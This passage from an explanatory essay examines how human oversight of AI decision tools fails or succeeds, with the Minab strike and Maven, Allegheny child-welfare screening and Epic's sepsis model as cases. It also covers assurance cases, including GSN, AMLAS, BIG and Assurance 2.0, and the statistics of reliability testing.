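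One analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019, but in a digital tool that had no connection to the targeting database, so the people who developed targets did not learn of them. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the record. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the central database dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual entry, its automated replacement is years late, and at least two other intelligence databases have never fed into it.

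The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, after the wall and the playground had appeared. In that case, the imagery's age cannot be the whole explanation, because someone checking it for signs of a school could have found the wall and the playground.

#### What Maven did

The site and many other potential targets were entered into the Maven Smart System, the site with its old classification, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. Maven, made by the American company Palantir, combines more than 150 kinds of data and lets staff plan strikes in one program. According to Military Times, it also uses Anthropic's language model Claude to rank targets by importance and draft a legal justification for each strike. Nobody has published the screen that reviewers saw for Minab.

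It seems clear that AI did not find the school and mistake it for a base. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported that people had probably put the compound on a target list compiled over decades, and that the military used AI mostly to identify unknown or moving targets. The Pentagon's 2024 figures for accuracy at recognising objects, about 60 per cent for Maven and 84 per cent for human analysts, therefore have little bearing on this case.

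Maven sped up the preparation of proposed target lists, which had taken staff hours in earlier conflicts. Much of it now took several minutes. The administration wanted an overwhelming opening assault, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Defense One concluded that Maven processes targets faster than people can validate them, although Pentagon policy still requires humans to select every target.

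The officials have not said how long anyone spent on Minab. The New Indian Express, summarising Bloomberg, says that staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days. If they had three days, one team working round the clock would have had a little over four minutes per target, and ten teams dividing the targets would have had about 43 minutes for each. Staff could have read a file in that time, but perhaps would not have been able to question it.

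#### Many reviewers and one record

Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders normally review targets. They could have discovered the school, which had its own website, appeared in Iranian business listings, and had a separate entrance visible in current satellite images. But confidence in the military classification reportedly stayed high at each stage.

A simplified example shows how several reviews can add very little. Suppose that each of five reviewers has an even chance of noticing a wrong record. If they investigate independently, the chance that all five miss it is

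$$0.5^5\approx 3\%$$

If only one of the five people looks at the site and the other four confirm that the file agrees with the database, the chance remains 50 per cent, even though each signature makes the next person more confident.

Two checks might have broken this pattern. One is target vetting, an optional review of whether the underlying intelligence is accurate. Commanders can order it, but it is unclear whether Centcom did. The other is a civilian-harm review, which includes mapping the civilians in an area. Such reviews had become routine, but Centcom's civilian-harm team, which the Pentagon had cut from ten people to one, never reviewed the site. The officials could not say whether a review would have raised doubts about Minab.

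Some Centcom personnel also expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials did not know where this expectation came from. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. People familiar with its contracts said that the government is mainly responsible for data quality, but that users of such tools often come to an understanding that differs from the written terms.

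If the officials are right, this was a less obvious form of automation bias. Without having to accept a bad recommendation against their own judgement, users took the absence of a warning as a sign that the record was sound, when the software may never have checked it.

#### Who was at fault

Albergotti's sources blamed the people who gather intelligence and maintain target lists, and thought AI probably would not have missed the school. Crootof blamed the whole target-selection process, and argued that the Pentagon had discarded practices designed to prevent this kind of mistake. The officials who spoke in September blamed over-reliance on AI, along with the outdated record, the rushed schedule and the staff cuts.

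These accounts are mostly compatible. People did not correct the record, and the way other people used Maven may have made the error harder to notice. How much each factor contributed is uncertain, because the officials are anonymous and belong to the institution under investigation, and Palantir has a product to defend.

A United Nations fact-finding mission went further in September, finding reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. It said that the United States had acted recklessly by failing to confirm that the building was a military objective. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission also said that US forces relied on intelligence about a senior Iranian commander at the site. This could change the explanation of what went wrong, because a tip about a commander's location may be quite recent,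 and correcting an old database entry would not show whether the tip was true.

### Explaining the target or checking the record

If Maven had displayed "Revolutionary Guard naval facility, high-priority organisation, fixed location" as its reasons for recommending the site, all three could have matched its calculation exactly. The first would still have been false, because a faithful explanation of a model with a wrong input repeats that input.

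A counterfactual explanation would have been little better. "If this were not a Guard facility, it would not be on the list" is true and identifies the fact that most needed checking. But a similar statement would have been true of every Guard facility on the list, so it would have given reviewers no reason to single out this facility.

It would have been more useful to let reviewers ask where the classification came from, as doctors could ask MYCIN how it had established a fact. The answer might have shown when the classification was entered, when the last image was taken and who had last confirmed the classification. A reviewer who saw that nobody had confirmed it for years could have asked for a new image. But old dates may have been too common to stand out. The Decoder reports that American target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old.

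Catching the error therefore required a check on the data by a person or system that did not rely on the same record. The easiest way would have been to connect the analyst's tool to the targeting database, since the note already existed. An explanation of Maven's output could not have mentioned the note, because Maven did not have it. Targeting experts have also suggested automatically comparing the data with public services such as Google Maps and sending anomalies to a person.

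Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work says it has already caught some. Nobody has published how many it misses, and that number matters more now because staff who already expected Maven to warn them have more reason to rely on it. For example, if 20 of 1,000 records are wrong and the function finds 18, reviewers who have just seen it find those errors may be less likely to check for the other two.

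Most of these aids would not help if reviews were very short. Yuval Abraham reported in *'Lavender': The AI machine directing Israel's bombing spree in Gaza* (+972 Magazine, 2024), citing unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds reviewing a person whom the Lavender system had marked as a militant, mainly to confirm that the target was male. The Israeli military disputes this account. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and says that analysts must examine each target independently. If the officers' account is right, such a review could catch little beyond a mistake about the target's sex, whatever explanation appeared on the screen.

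### Screeners who resisted a faulty score

Staff who answer calls about suspected child abuse and neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, handled a faulty system better. They decide which calls the county should investigate. Since 2016 a tool has given them a score from 1 to 20, based on county records, for the risk that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. The county investigates calls with the highest scores by default, and a screener needs a supervisor's approval to make an exception.

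For a time, a technical fault fed some wrong inputs into the tool, so it displayed some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used this as an accidental experiment in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. They recalculated what each score should have been and compared it with the score the screener saw. They could then check whether screeners treated two calls with the same displayed score differently when one of the scores was wrong.

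Screeners were less likely to follow a score when it misstated the risk, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They did not know about the fault and had no explanation of the score.

The screeners could do this because they had information besides the score. They knew what the caller had alleged, which the tool did not use, and could look up the family's history. If the tool had missed a series of earlier reports, a screener could find them and question the low score. The screeners were also making a routine decision rather than responding to an incoming missile.

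The fault in this study did not affect calls at random, so calls with wrong scores may have differed from the rest in other ways, although the researchers adjusted for some of these differences. The recalculated score is also only the estimate the tool was meant to give, so if the tool was badly designed, moving towards that score did not necessarily lead to a better decision for the child. Screeners also still followed some of the wrong scores.

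Still, these were professionals making real decisions, and they caught errors that nobody had planted. The dispatcher could do the same as long as she hears the caller herself instead of relying on the transcript.

### A sepsis model in a new hospital

Staff cannot detect some faults from any single case. Epic, a large American supplier of medical records software, sells a model that repeatedly estimates a hospital patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model before Wong and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021).

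Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but in Michigan it was 0.63. Guessing would score 0.5. The results below use a threshold in the range that Epic recommended.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, and about seven in eight of its alerts were false. It was weakest at finding the patients hospitals most needed it to find, those whose doctors had not given them antibiotics in time. They made up only 183 of the 843 patients it caught, or one for every 38 alerts. The Copenhagen software had a similar weakness with cardiac arrests.

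A doctor looking at one alert could examine the patient and order tests, but these would not show that the model had missed 1,709 other cases. Explanations would not have shown this either. An explanation such as "high heart rate, raised white cell count" can accurately describe why the model raised an alert and give the doctor a sensible reason for concern, even if most such alerts are false. Wong and colleagues found the problem by comparing the model's output with the patients' outcomes, as Afroogh and colleagues recommend.

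Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before using it. Changing the threshold trades missed cases against false alarms but does not change the AUC. A more plausible defense is that Epic developed the model with a definition of sepsis based on billing codes, while the Michigan team used clinical criteria. For a hospital that wants to treat sepsis earlier, the clinical criteria are probably the better test. The study evaluated the model alone and did not measure how doctors respond to its alerts.

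### Counting what nobody investigates

The military cases show that human control can fail when nobody reads a correct number on a screen, or when a wrong label passes several reviews because each reviewer relies on the one before. That is enough reason to design against these failures, but we can't tell from these cases how often they happen, because people investigated them only after someone had died.

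The difficulty is easy to see in a simple formula:

accidents = uses × share of outputs that are wrong × share of wrong outputs that nobody catches

One accident could come from 1,000 uses of a system that is wrong 1 per cent of the time, with people catching 90 per cent of its errors. It could also come from 100,000 uses of a system that is wrong 0.1 per cent of the time, with people catching 99 per cent of its errors. Investigators might find the same chain of events in both cases, though the accident rate per use in the second is one-hundredth of that in the first.

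The totals for Patriot are public, which is unusual. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine enemy ballistic missiles during the campaign. Two fatal mistakes in 41,000 flights is a low rate, but the batteries engaged all nine missiles, so two of the eleven objects they engaged in these incidents were friendly aircraft. Because friendly aircraft so outnumbered enemy missiles, even a very small chance of misclassification was too large.

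US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in a day, but no public source gives the corresponding figure for Minab of how many proposed targets reviewers removed because a record was out of date. Any such removals would be successes of human control, but journalists and investigators have little to examine when nobody strikes a target.

Such successes are usually recorded only by accident. On 2 July 1988, the day before the Vincennes fired, another American warship, the USS Halsey, warned away a potentially threatening Iranian F-14. The investigation report mentions this in one sentence, as background to the disaster. De-Arteaga and colleagues could study the errors that screeners caught in Allegheny County only because the county had kept both the scores it displayed, including the wrong ones, and the screeners' decisions.

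## How an assurance case argues that a system can be relied on

A call centre has to decide whether to install the dispatch tool before anyone can count the tool's mistakes there. Its managers might have test results, a trial from another country and the supplier's claims, and someone has to judge whether this evidence justifies using the tool. An assurance case sets out the reasoning behind that judgement so that other people can look for weak points.

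### From Windscale to Piper Alpha

The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the 1957 fire at the Windscale plant. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) links this to a change in how regulators worked. Previously, regulators wrote detailed rules and checked that companies followed them. Now they set a goal, and the company that built or ran the system had to choose how to meet it and justify that choice. The company usually knows the system best, and detailed rules can fall behind a fast-changing technology.

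Other industries followed after disasters of their own. In July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended that operators be required to submit a safety case for each installation. Preparing it was meant to satisfy the operators themselves, as well as the regulator, that they understood and were controlling their risks. British railways adopted safety cases after the King's Cross fire of 1987 and the Clapham rail crash of 1988, and high-rise housing did so after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017.

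This history explains why safety cases appeal to people who work on AI, since no regulator could keep a detailed rulebook for neural networks up to date. It also shows the main risk, which is that companies write the argument for their own systems.

### Claims, reasoning and evidence

An assurance case starts with a top claim, such as "the dispatch tool is acceptably safe to use in this control room". Nobody can test this claim until the people writing the case specify its context: which version of the tool, which callers, which staff, and what "acceptably safe" means. They also list their assumptions, which are statements they rely on without proving them within the case, for example that the dispatcher always hears the caller directly.

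The people writing the case then split the top claim into sub-claims that are easier to check, and keep splitting until evidence can support each one. At every split they explain why the claim above must be true if the claims below it are. This explanation is the step people most often skip. Suppose a supplier reports that its model detected 85 per cent of cardiac arrests in recorded calls, and concludes that the tool will help patients. Even if the figure is correct, the conclusion also requires that the recordings resemble this centre's calls and that dispatchers do better with the warnings than without them. In Copenhagen, a model with that detection rate did not significantly improve dispatchers' recognition of cardiac arrests. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) found a similar gap in a published case template for advanced AI, which gives evidence for the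 claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack but no argument connecting the evidence to the claim.

Engineers often draw these arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Rectangles hold claims, called goals, and circles hold items of evidence, called solutions. A parallelogram between a goal and its sub-goals holds the strategy, the reasoning behind the split. Rounded boxes hold context, and ovals hold assumptions and justifications. Arrows run down from each claim to its support. A small diamond under a box marks an argument that still needs developing, and a black square marks a step that has a separate argument for why readers should be confident in it.

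A reader can start at the top and ask "how do you know?" at each box until reaching a circle, much as doctors could question MYCIN by typing HOW. The drawing makes missing support easy to see, but it doesn't make a bad argument valid.

### A small case for the dispatch tool

The top claim could be that, in this control room, the tool helps dispatchers recognise more cardiac arrests without unacceptable delays for other patients. The strategy is to divide the argument by the main ways this claim could be false, which gives five sub-claims.

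| Sub-claim | Evidence for it | What explanations can add |
|---|---|---|
| The requirements cover the ways the tool could harm patients | Hazard analysis by dispatchers, doctors and engineers | Very little, because a model's output cannot reveal a requirement that nobody wrote |
| The data match this centre's callers | Counts of arrests by language, accent and line quality | A sign that the model relies on some quirk of the recordings |
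| The model performs well enough | Missed arrests and false alarms on calls the developers never saw | Possible causes of the errors, but not how many there are |
| The tool fits the control room | Simulated shifts, then a live trial | Nothing, and reading them takes time |
| A dispatcher can notice and correct an error | Tests that include wrong warnings and missed arrests | A pointer to the fact most worth checking, if tests confirm that it helps |

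The requirements have to deal with two hazards, a missed cardiac arrest and a false alarm that ties up an ambulance. *A Review of the Commercially Available ECG Detection and Transmission Systems* gives figures from recorded Copenhagen calls that show how the two conflict. The software detected 84.1 per cent of arrests, compared with 72.5 per cent for dispatchers, but it correctly ruled out an arrest in only 97.3 per cent of the other calls, compared with 98.8 per cent for dispatchers. Among 100,000 calls with 700 arrests, the software would find about 81 more arrests and raise about 1,490 more false alarms, or about 18 for each extra arrest found. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many ambulances the centre has and what the other patients are waiting for. The assurance case has to include a limit and the names of those who agreed to it.

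The claim about data can be hard to support. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* (Sujan, Thimbleby and colleagues, 2022) sets out a plan for a safety case for using software from Corti, a Danish company, in the Welsh Ambulance Service. Corti's platform had been piloted in Copenhagen. Its developers had trained it on Danish, Swedish, American English and Australian English, and were still testing British English. In Wales it would also have to understand Welsh, but so few people report cardiac arrests in Welsh that there might not be enough calls to train it. The plan therefore requires the developers to argue, with evidence, that the system can handle these calls. If they can't, an honest safety case would exclude Welsh-language calls from the operating conditions, and the display would have to show the dispatcher that the tool was not assessing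 the call.

For the claim about the control room, the Welsh team planned to interview 15 to 20 staff, including call operators, paramedics, managers and IT workers, about training, working practices and how to investigate incidents. It also planned to test the software in a simulated control room, measuring workload as well as speed. Sujan and colleagues suggest that the Copenhagen warnings may have failed to help because there were too many false alarms or because the dispatchers were already too good to improve much. A call centre would need to know which reason applied, because it could fix the false alarms by changing the threshold, but if its dispatchers were already that good, it might not need the tool.

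The claim that a dispatcher can correct an error has the least support from existing research. A team could test it by playing dispatchers recorded calls with some wrong warnings mixed in and counting how many of the wrong warnings they overrule. The test should also include cardiac arrests for which the tool gives no warning. Those calls include the most dangerous errors, and an explanation that appears with a warning can't help with them.

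The University of York's *ASsuring Safe artificial Intelligence in ambulance Service 999 Triaging (ASSIST)*, the web page for the Welsh project, reports that work on the safety argument had begun. The team had worked out the requirements for the ambulance service and the approach to data, but still had to adapt and test the technology. The page therefore shows what such a case would require, but not whether the software would satisfy it.

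### Building evidence for the model with AMLAS

The claim about the model's performance needs the most technical work. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out a six-stage method for supporting it. Each stage ends with a GSN argument template that a team fills in with the details of its project. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the method to a pedestrian emergency braking system. According to the paper, the process produces 34 items of safety evidence.

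**Scoping** starts from the possible harm. The team describes the system and its surroundings, works out how the model could contribute to a hazard, and decides which safety requirements the model itself must meet. Those requirements can be lighter if ordinary software provides a backup. A person may also serve as the backup, but the guidance tells teams to account for automation bias in that case.

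In the **requirements** stage, the team turns these needs into properties it can measure. For a self-driving car, one requirement derived from "identify pedestrians at the crossing" is that the box the model draws round a person be at most 10 per cent too large in any dimension. A model could meet such a requirement and still be dangerous, so the team has to use experts or simulations to confirm that the requirement captures the original need. The requirements must cover both performance and robustness, meaning good performance on inputs that differ somewhat from the training data. Interpretability counts as a safety requirement only if the team can link it to a safety outcome. A supplier who wanted credit for highlighting words would have to show that the highlighting helps dispatchers avoid harm.

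For **data management**, the team specifies how relevant, complete, accurate and balanced the data must be, and then checks the data against the specification. Hawkins and colleagues describe a model for predicting acute kidney failure whose training data came 93.6 per cent from men, although hospitals would use it for women too. Completeness is hard to achieve because conditions can combine in so many ways. In another of their examples, a system has to recognise 43 kinds of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight degrees of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations. A dispatch tool that had to cope with six accents, four levels of line quality, five kinds of background noise and three kinds of caller would have 360. The 1,110 confirmed arrests in the Copenhagen trial would give an average of about three for each combination, and in practice many combinations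 would have none. The method allows such gaps, but the team has to record them and explain why they are tolerable.

The team also sets aside data for verification, including many difficult cases, and hides it from the developers. Otherwise the developers could adjust the model until it passed those cases without making it better at similar ones.

During **model learning**, developers train candidate models, test them, and log the reasons for their choices. Habli and colleagues give an example of changing a model to reduce a hazard. The software recommended doses of a drug that raises blood pressure in patients with sepsis, and a sudden change of dose can seriously harm them. The first version recommended a sudden change in 35 per cent of cases, while clinicians had made one in 3 per cent of the same cases. After the researchers penalised sudden changes in training and gave the model information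 about the size of each change, the figure fell to 8 per cent, still nearly three times the clinicians' rate. The reduction doesn't show that patients would do better.

In the **verification** stage, people sufficiently independent of the developers check every requirement with at least one test or mathematical proof. Hawkins and colleagues warn that a proof may have little practical meaning. For example, a proof that an image classifier gives the same answer if no pixel changes by more than 0.06 is little evidence of how it performs in rain. If the requirements include interpretability, people have to evaluate the explanations. For example, doctors could try to interpret the map that an eye-disease system produces, without seeing the system's diagnosis. That map is a step in the system's calculation. If a tool instead generates its explanation afterward, it would also need tests of faithfulness,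 which check whether the explanation reflects how the tool reached its answer.

Finally, in **deployment**, the team installs the model in the larger system, runs realistic scenarios and logs erroneous behaviour. If the team finds problems at any stage, it may return to an earlier one.

AMLAS covers only the machine-learning component, and Hawkins and colleagues tell readers not to use it in isolation.

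### The BIG argument and the wider system

Habli and colleagues propose fitting such a model-level argument into a larger case that is balanced, integrated and grounded (BIG). A balanced case weighs safety against other values such as privacy and fairness, an integrated one connects the technical and social parts of the argument, and a grounded one uses established safety practice, such as starting from hazards.

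The top layer of the assurance case is an ethical argument about who benefits, who bears the risk and whether people keep enough control over decisions. The next layer is a safety argument for the whole system, including its users and organisation. Below that are arguments about the AI models, with separate patterns for models trained for one purpose (where AMLAS fits) and for general-purpose models.

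In the Welsh project, the ethical layer would examine how the tool affects different groups of callers, which average accuracy does not show. If the tool worked only in English, Welsh-speaking callers would get no help from it but might still wait longer when its false alarms tied up ambulances. One claim in the BIG argument is that no group bears risk without benefit. The service could not support that claim by showing that the tool saved more lives overall.

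The approach also requires the case to prove that humans have control. Habli and colleagues note that staff may not feel safe disagreeing with an AI, which makes them a weaker safeguard. A dispatch centre that disciplined people for ignoring a correct warning, but never for following a wrong one, would teach them to follow every warning, and nobody could discover this by testing the model. The argument also covers whether explanations give the people who receive them the right amount of true, relevant and clear information.

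Few projects have examined the wider system in this way. *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* (Preston, Sujan and Habli, 2025) reviewed 22 projects from a York programme and found that only the Welsh ambulance project had used a method for understanding the whole working environment. It also noted that some projects called themselves human-centred mainly because their technology affected people.

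Even a complete case would leave gaps. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) look for the causes in the uncertainty of the assurance arguments. They conclude that combining extensions to conventional methods may partly reduce the gaps between AI and other safety-critical systems. Experienced practitioners who reviewed another set of assurance principles for *Assurance of Safety-Critical AI-Enabled Capabilities* (2026) found critical gaps in data governance, explainability and the way people and autonomous systems work together. The dispatch case has its weakest evidence in these areas, and BIG gives them a place in the argument without supplying that evidence. Habli and colleagues say case studies of real AI systems are urgently needed.

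### Relying on the AI for less

Another approach is to design the system so that less depends on the AI. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue that conventional safety engineering requires people to understand critical components almost completely. Engineers show that the specification meets the requirements, that the software meets the specification, and that anything extra in the software does no harm. A neural network fails this last check in particular, because training may have taught it patterns that nobody specified. Where failures have to be extremely rare, as in aircraft, testing can't make up for this lack of understanding.

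Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend surrounding the AI with guards, which are simpler components that check or limit its actions. Ideally, the guards are ordinary software that engineers can verify in the usual way. They call this the dependability view. In the trustworthiness view, engineers instead try to gather enough evidence about the AI to rely on it directly. Bloomfield and Rushby expect most systems to need some of both.

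If the dispatch tool could send ambulances on its own, a guard might block any automatic dispatch that would leave a district with fewer than two free vehicles, and pass the decision to a dispatcher. The guard would only need to count vehicles in a database. The engineers could then claim that false alarms will never leave the district without a free ambulance, even if the model gives a warning on every call. This claim is much stronger than any they could make about the model, and they could make it without explaining the model's warnings.

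A guard against missed arrests is more difficult because it has to know what the caller said. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the same problem in self-driving cars, where a guard may need AI to see other vehicles. They suggest several ways to limit the trust placed in such a guard, including explanations, very narrow operating conditions and diversity, which means using components that are unlikely to fail together. A second speech model that failed on the same unfamiliar accents as the first would add as little as the Minab reviewers did by relying on the same record. The team would therefore have to measure how often the two models fail together.

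The centre already has a simpler safeguard. Dispatchers can ask on every call whether the patient is awake and breathing normally, and start instructions for chest compressions if the answer to both is no, whatever the tool displays. The tool can then add a warning but can't cancel the standard procedure. This protects patients only if dispatchers keep asking as carefully as before. The Copenhagen trial could not measure whether they do, and the centre would have to check.

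For a decision-support tool, limiting what depends on the AI seems a better starting point than trying to prove that the AI is trustworthy. But a tool that can do only what a simple safeguard can check can't help with the unusual calls on which the safeguard fails.

### The Nimrod and the conclusion people want

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a recent safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led an independent review, reported in 2009 that the safety case had missed the dangers behind the fire. The people responsible for it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because the type had been flying for more than 30 years, so they treated the work largely as paperwork.

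People who have to show that a system is safe naturally look for evidence that it is, and they may also have a contract to complete or a launch date to meet. They can end up writing a long, well-organised document whose conclusion would have been the same whatever the facts. Feakins and colleagues call this "paper safety".

A buyer learns almost nothing from a convincing assurance case, even if every page is accurate, when skilled authors can write one for nearly any system, safe or unsafe. Suppose 20 of 100 dispatch tools are unsafe, and skilled authors can write a convincing case for all 80 safe tools and for 18 of the unsafe ones. Before reading anything, a buyer should put the chance that a tool is unsafe at 20 per cent. After reading a convincing case for it, the buyer should put the chance at 18 in 98, or about 18 per cent.

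Feakins and colleagues discuss a similar objection from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper case does collect evidence about risks, throughout development, and that Greenblatt's objection applies to cases written at the end. The reply is reasonable, but it describes good practice, which the people who wrote the Nimrod safety case were also supposed to follow. Habli and colleagues concede that robust evidence that safety cases work as a way of regulating is lacking, and that industries adopt them largely because the idea seems sensible. Much of the research on cases for AI also comes from a small group of researchers. Ibrahim Habli of York is an author of AMLAS, the BIG argument, the Welsh protocol, the review of the 22 projects and the critique by Feakins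 and colleagues.

### Looking for reasons to say no

One remedy is to make a case's authors search for counter-arguments. Bloomfield and Rushby, who helped to introduce structured safety cases, have since developed a version called Assurance 2.0, which *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025) describes as more rigorous and critical. It uses defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim or a step in the argument. For the dispatch tool, a defeater might be "the test calls date from before this centre began serving rural districts". The case's authors must then find evidence from rural calls, exclude those calls from the claim, or leave the doubt on record for whoever approves the tool.

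Explanations are more useful for finding defeaters in an assurance case than for proving that a model is sound. If a feature attribution gives a high score to a beep in the recording, an engineer can remove the beep and rerun the model. If the warning disappears, the case has a serious defeater. Attribution methods are often wrong, but here the rerun has confirmed the fault. Even a large number of sensible-looking attributions would not show that the model is sound.

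Another proposal, from Clymer and colleagues, is to review the safety case alongside a "risk case", in which a second team argues against approval. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, and that the British Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea. Their objection is more about the method's history than about whether a second team would find faults that the first team missed. A buyer could test that fairly cheaply on a few safety cases with known faults.

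Independent review makes it harder for an unsafe system to be approved because its case is convincing. In the invented example, suppose a reviewer rejects 12 of the 18 unsafe tools with convincing cases, and wrongly rejects 8 of the 80 safe ones. Of the 78 tools approved, 6 are unsafe, so approval now reduces the risk from 20 per cent to under 8. The reviewer needs access to the model and test data, and must be able to reject a case without losing the next contract. In the Welsh project, two authors of the protocol work for Corti and help to develop and market the system, as the protocol declares. Their knowledge is valuable, but their role at the company makes outside review more necessary. AI companies have begun to allow such reviews, and *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports on one at Google DeepMind.

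Authors can also state how confident they are in each claim. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes how Assurance 2.0 carries confidence upwards from the evidence to the top claim. If a team is 95 per cent confident in each of the dispatch tool's five sub-claims, and the top claim needs all of them, then its confidence that all five are true lies between

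$$1-5\times0.05=75\%\quad\text{and}\quad 95\%$$

depending on how far the doubts overlap. If they are independent, it is 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent. Any doubt about the reasoning that connects the claims lowers confidence in the conclusion further. The numbers are judgements and authors can inflate them, but a manager who sees "77 per cent" will ask better questions than one who sees "acceptably safe".

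An assurance case helps only if the people who approve the tool understand the case. *Understanding* (2026) warns that safety cases can become separated from the understanding needed for responsible decisions, and that this matters as much as how efficiently automation can generate them. For example, a shift commander who hasn't seen the defeater about rural calls won't know to watch for the problem it describes.

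### Keeping the case true

The final remedy is to treat the case as a description of a system that will change. This is especially important if the supplier builds the dispatch tool on another company's general-purpose language model. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that the other company may update the model without the finished system's owner having any control over it. After an update, the name on the screen is the same, but the evidence describes a model that is no longer in use.

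Lee and colleagues offer reusable templates for assurance cases, including a pattern for updates, and propose linking claims to live measurements. Templates can help authors avoid omissions, but they can also make it easier to produce a case that looks complete without much thought, which was the problem with the Nimrod safety case. For a control room, the most useful part is the link between a claim and the event that would undermine it. The dispatch case could require the centre to rerun the hidden test calls before accepting a new model version, and to switch the warnings off if false alarms exceed the agreed limit.

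Feakins and colleagues add that a case should begin during development, long before anyone decides whether to deploy the system. They criticise many recent advanced AI cases for arguing mainly that a finished model is safe because its developers tested it and found no serious problems. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout their design, and that testing is only one reason to trust them. A call centre that buys a finished model can't make those decisions itself, but it can ask the supplier for records of them. If the supplier has none, the case should include that fact next to the claim about the model's performance.

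## How testing and monitoring support a claim of reliability

Much of the evidence in an assurance case comes from tests, and people can easily read more into a good result than it supports. Suppose a supplier claims that the dispatch tool freezes the dispatcher's screen on fewer than one call in 10,000. A test team runs the tool on 1,000 recorded calls, and the screen never freezes. A tool that froze the screen on one call in 1,000, ten times the claimed maximum, would pass that test 37 per cent of the time.

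### What zero failures show

If a tool fails on each call with probability *p*, and one call has no influence on the next, the chance that it gets through *n* calls without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a perfect test, statisticians usually set this chance to 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\;\Rightarrow\; n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx-3\;\Rightarrow\; p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

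The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) almost equals −*p* when *p* is small. After 1,000 calls without a failure, the team can claim a failure rate below about 3 in 1,000. To claim a rate below 1 in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 calls without a failure. If the tool fails once, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the team needs about 47,000 calls to make the same claim. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends the zero-failure limit, called the "rule of three", to surgeons, who might otherwise take a run of operations without complications as proof that a technique is safe.

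As *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains, 95 per cent confidence in the limit means that a tool with a higher failure rate would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of a perfect test. It doesn't mean there is a 95 per cent chance that this tool meets the limit. If 100 suppliers submitted tools that froze on exactly one call in 10,000, about five would pass the 30,000-call test. If those were the only tools submitted, every tool that passed would have that failure rate.

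To calculate the chance that a particular tool is good enough, an assessor must start with a belief based on other evidence, such as the tool's design or the record of similar tools, and update it with the test results. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) showed in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that, for an assessor with no prior knowledge, a system that has run for *t* hours without a failure has only a 50 per cent chance of running another *t* hours without one. An aircraft's critical software may have to fail less than once in a billion hours, and nobody can test it for that long. A strong prior belief reduces the testing needed, but when tests produce few or no failures, the conclusion depends mostly on that belief.

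### The miles a self-driving car would need

The best-known use of this arithmetic is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organisation RAND, which calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, and three divided by that rate is 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

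That is the minimum, for cars that never have a fatal crash. Other questions take much longer to answer.

| What the test should establish, with 95% confidence | Miles for deaths | Miles for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if there are no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| The rate is lower than for human drivers, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million |

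With the figures in the last row, the test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety by test-driving alone before selling the cars.

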